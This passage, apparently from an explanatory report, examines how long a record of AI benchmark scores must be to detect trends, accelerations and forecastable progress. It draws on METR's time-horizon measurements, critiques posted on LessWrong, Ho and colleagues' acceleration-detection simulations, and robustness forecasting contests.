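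Other reasonable choices mostly lower the figure. Using only tasks that METR keeps private gives 7 hours 11 minutes. One attempt to correct errors in the estimated task lengths gives 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR regards it as very uncertain. People had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at 8 hours or more, so most of those lengths are estimates. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

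Either adjustment would move Opus 4.6 back by about three months of progress. That would barely change a trend fitted over three years, but it could erase an apparent acceleration over the last six months. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the recent speed-up is real or a statistical artifact.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts the trend over several years but argues that noise hides it over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, yet the two models' intervals overlap substantially. Another LessWrong critique, *How to game the METR plot*, counts only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were.

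The series is also close to the longest time horizon that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the suite can't put a firm upper limit on a very strong model's time horizon. At a doubling time of 129 days, a time horizon of 12 hours would grow to 16 hours in less than two months.

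### Which curves the data can distinguish

If the doubling time is steady, the horizon grows exponentially and forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, compared that line with two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off, all fitted on the logarithmic scale to METR's newer data. The four fitted almost equally well, with the same average prediction error to three decimal places, but their forecasts differed strongly. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others eventually did.

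A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. The author then refitted all four curves to the old and new data together. The fits were still close, but because of a kink in the earlier data, no single smooth curve described the data well.

METR reports on its results page that, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the early part of a logistic curve is visible, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

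The two positions are closer than they sound, because METR has ruled out curves that differ greatly from an exponential over six years, while the critique concerns curves that differ only slightly so far. METR's remark about ceilings supports the critique on one point, since data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule one out. The choice of curve hardly matters for a forecast of the next few months, but it can matter more than the fitted pace for a forecast of several years.

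The discussion also raised an uncertainty that matters less to forecasts than its size suggests. For one recent model, METR put the 80% horizon, the length of task the model completes four times in five, at 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, and 5 minutes for a task chosen at random. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. In one of the author's scenarios, switching between the average-difficulty and random-task definitions moved the forecast date by only about 0.9 years, because it changed the level of the curve much more than its slope.

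### How much longer an acceleration takes to detect

The simplest acceleration to test for occurs on a known date, exactly halfway through the record. The derivation below is again adapted for this report.

Over n years with k models a year, the standard error of a single trend line is about scatter × √(12 ÷ (k × n³)). Each half of the record lasts n/2 years. Halving n makes n³ eight times smaller, so the slope in each half has a standard error √8 times as large, or about 2.8 times. The acceleration is the difference between the two slopes. Their errors are independent, so the standard error grows by another factor of √2:

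standard error of the change in pace ≈ 4 × scatter × √(12 ÷ (k × n³))

An analyst who requires the two lines to meet at the change gets the same result.

If the pace doubles, the change is as large as the original pace, but its standard error is four times that of the pace, so the record must be 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times as long. If the pace rises by half, the change is half the original pace, and the factor becomes 8^(2/3), or 4. Detecting that the pace has halved also requires a record 4 times as long.

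For the earlier robustness benchmark, detecting a trend of 10 points a year takes 2.0 years with four models a year. Detecting a doubling of that pace takes about 5.1 years and 20 models, and detecting a 50% rise takes about 8.1 years and 32 models.

Few benchmarks could supply such a record. Over 5.1 years, scores that rose by 10 points a year and then by 20 would gain about 76 points, nearly the whole usable range of a new test. If the pace rose by only 50%, scores would gain about 101 points over the required period, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. More frequent testing, at 12 models a year, shortens the time needed to detect a doubling of the pace to 3.5 years, during which scores rise by 53 points.

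A break in a record is harder to establish when its date is unknown, because an analyst who looks for the most striking break is testing many dates and keeping the best. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

### Detecting an acceleration within months

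Ho and colleagues appear to have done far better at detecting acceleration. They simulated AI progress, made the models' capabilities improve faster from a chosen moment, and tested whether the change could be detected on the researchers' combined scale. Their method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up together.

Their program generated models with known capabilities and benchmarks with known difficulties, then simulated each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. It then fitted two connected lines, mainly to the leading models, and chose the date of the bend from the data. If the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set threshold, it reported an acceleration.

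The simulated data were much richer than any robustness record. One example had 600 models over ten years, or 60 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units around a trend of 0.35 units a year. That scatter equals less than two months of progress, compared with six months in the robustness example. The acceleration also came after about seven years of steady growth, so the earlier pace was already well known.

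When the earlier line is known almost exactly, the analyst needs to estimate only the slope after the change. The new line starts from a known point, which replaces the 12 in the formula with a 3:

years after the change = [3.3 × √(3/k) × scatter ÷ increase in pace]^(2/3)

With 60 models a year, a scatter of 0.05 and an increase of 0.35 units a year, the formula gives 0.22 years, or 2.7 months. The close match with the simulations is partly luck, because the formula uses every model and a known date, and Ho and colleagues' method uses neither. Still, the match suggests that dense data, low scatter and a long earlier record can account for most of the difference in speed.

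By the same formula, detecting a doubling in the robustness benchmark's pace, from 10 to 20 points a year, would take another 1.3 years and about five models in the best case, where the old pace is already known exactly.

The simulations also match the formula on noise. When the noise rose eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the formula's prediction of 8^(2/3), or 4 times. The match is worse for the size of the acceleration. The formula predicts that a fourfold acceleration takes about half as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulations it took only slightly less time. Something other than scatter must have limited the method, perhaps the wait for new leading models.

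The two approaches also have very different false alarm rates. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The formula allows a 5% false alarm rate, and half of those false alarms would be slowdowns. Accepting a 38% chance of a false acceleration would reduce the 3.3 in the formula to about 1.6, and the time needed to detect a doubling would fall from 5.1 years to about 3.1.

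Suppose the pace really doubles in 20 of 100 periods, and a method detects 18 of those. With a 38% false-alarm rate, it also reports accelerations in about 30 of the other 80 periods, so most of its alarms are false. With a 5% rate, it would give only four false alarms. Ho and colleagues recommend their method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems the right use for it.

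On real data, the method found that the growth rate of capability changed in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The ratio of the two rates was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 for counting as an acceleration. A slightly different set of benchmarks could have put the ratio over the threshold, so its value is more informative than whether it passed.

METR's original paper suggested a similar change in 2024, from a doubling time of seven months to about four. This offers some support, although the two analyses cover many of the same models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that argues for growth of about ten times a year, notes that METR's early evidence for the change came from only six data points. The post also predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

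### What a short record can predict

Forecasts inherit the error in the slope and multiply it by the distance ahead. For a straight trend, the standard error of a prediction for a single new model, made f years after the record ends, is:

scatter × √(1 + 1/(kn) + 12 × (n/2 + f)² ÷ (k × n³))

The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, the next term for error in the line's height, and the last for error in its slope. With two years of scores from eight models, just enough to detect the trend in the robustness example, a forecast one year ahead has a 95% range of about ±20 points. With four years and 16 models, the range narrows to ±13. A longer record can't bring it below about ±10, because individual models would still scatter around the line.

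These ranges apply only if the straight-line trend continues. The record can't guarantee that it will, so the best check is to compare old forecasts with what happened.

One such test began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the photograph collection described earlier, under the usual limit on how much an attacker can change each image.

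The forecasters had only a short record to draw on. A straight line through RobustBench's three year-end records from 2018 to 2020 reaches 84% by the middle of 2022, while continuing at the pace of 2020 alone gives 75%. The forecasters predicted about 70%, lower than either extrapolation, according to Steinhardt's review of the first year, *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

The actual record in June 2022 was 66.6% and didn't pass 70% until 2023. The forecasters rightly expected progress to slow, but it slowed more than they expected. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they erred by much more in the other direction, predicting about 13% when the result was about 50%. One year of results on four benchmarks can't establish that robustness forecasts are usually too high, but it does show that forecasters can't safely assume robustness will beat expectations whenever capability does.

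Later tests on general capability mostly found that forecasts were too low. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the leading models released before September 2024 and extended it over the following year, where it fell slightly below the actual results. They had deliberately chosen a hard case, since the first reasoning models appeared just after the cutoff and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

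METR's time horizons rose further above the original trend. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. At the paper's doubling time of seven months, they would have grown about 2.4 times. The author also warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

Such checks are still rare. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging its methods. Language models drafted most of the report under the researchers' direction.

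A benchmark's maintainer can run a similar test by hiding the latest year of scores, fitting a trend to the rest and comparing the prediction with the hidden scores. If each fit needs at least two years of scores, one test requires a three-year record, and three tests on separate years require five. The maintainer should also choose the type of curve before looking at the hidden scores, since trying several and reporting the best would overstate how well the trend predicts.

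Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's new tasks. If horizons kept doubling at the rate measured since 2024, they would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in February 2027. The rate since 2023 gives August 2027, and the rate since 2019 gives July 2028. The forecast also depends on the version of the benchmark, as Costa argues. Using the old tasks' figures for Opus 4.5 and for the rate since 2023 moves the date from August 2027 to March 2028. All these dates assume exponential growth and rely on one organisation's measurements.

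### Matching the claim to the record

The table applies these calculations to the robustness benchmark, with a trend of 10 points a year, a scatter of 5 points and four comparable models a year. The standard in the row on pace is stricter than the one for detection. A trend that is only just detectable has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points a year. Narrowing that interval to within a quarter of the true pace takes a record about 1.8 times as long.

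| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One model did better than another | Comparable scores for both, with a gap larger than measurement error | 2 models, and a gap of about 7 points on a test with 200 attacks |
| Scores are rising | Enough models over enough time to rule out a flat trend | About 2 years, 8 or 9 models |
| Scores rise at a given pace | A narrow interval for the slope, and similar results from other starting dates | About 3.6 years, 14 models |
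| The pace has doubled | Good estimates of the pace before and after a date chosen in advance | About 5.1 years, 20 models, with the change halfway |
| The pace has risen by half | The same, with about 1.6 times as long a record as for a doubling | About 8.1 years, 32 models, more than a 100-point scale allows |
| Scores will reach a level by a date | A well-measured pace, a reason to expect the same curve to continue, and successful forecasts of hidden scores | One year ahead, ±20 points from 2 years of scores or ±13 from 4 |
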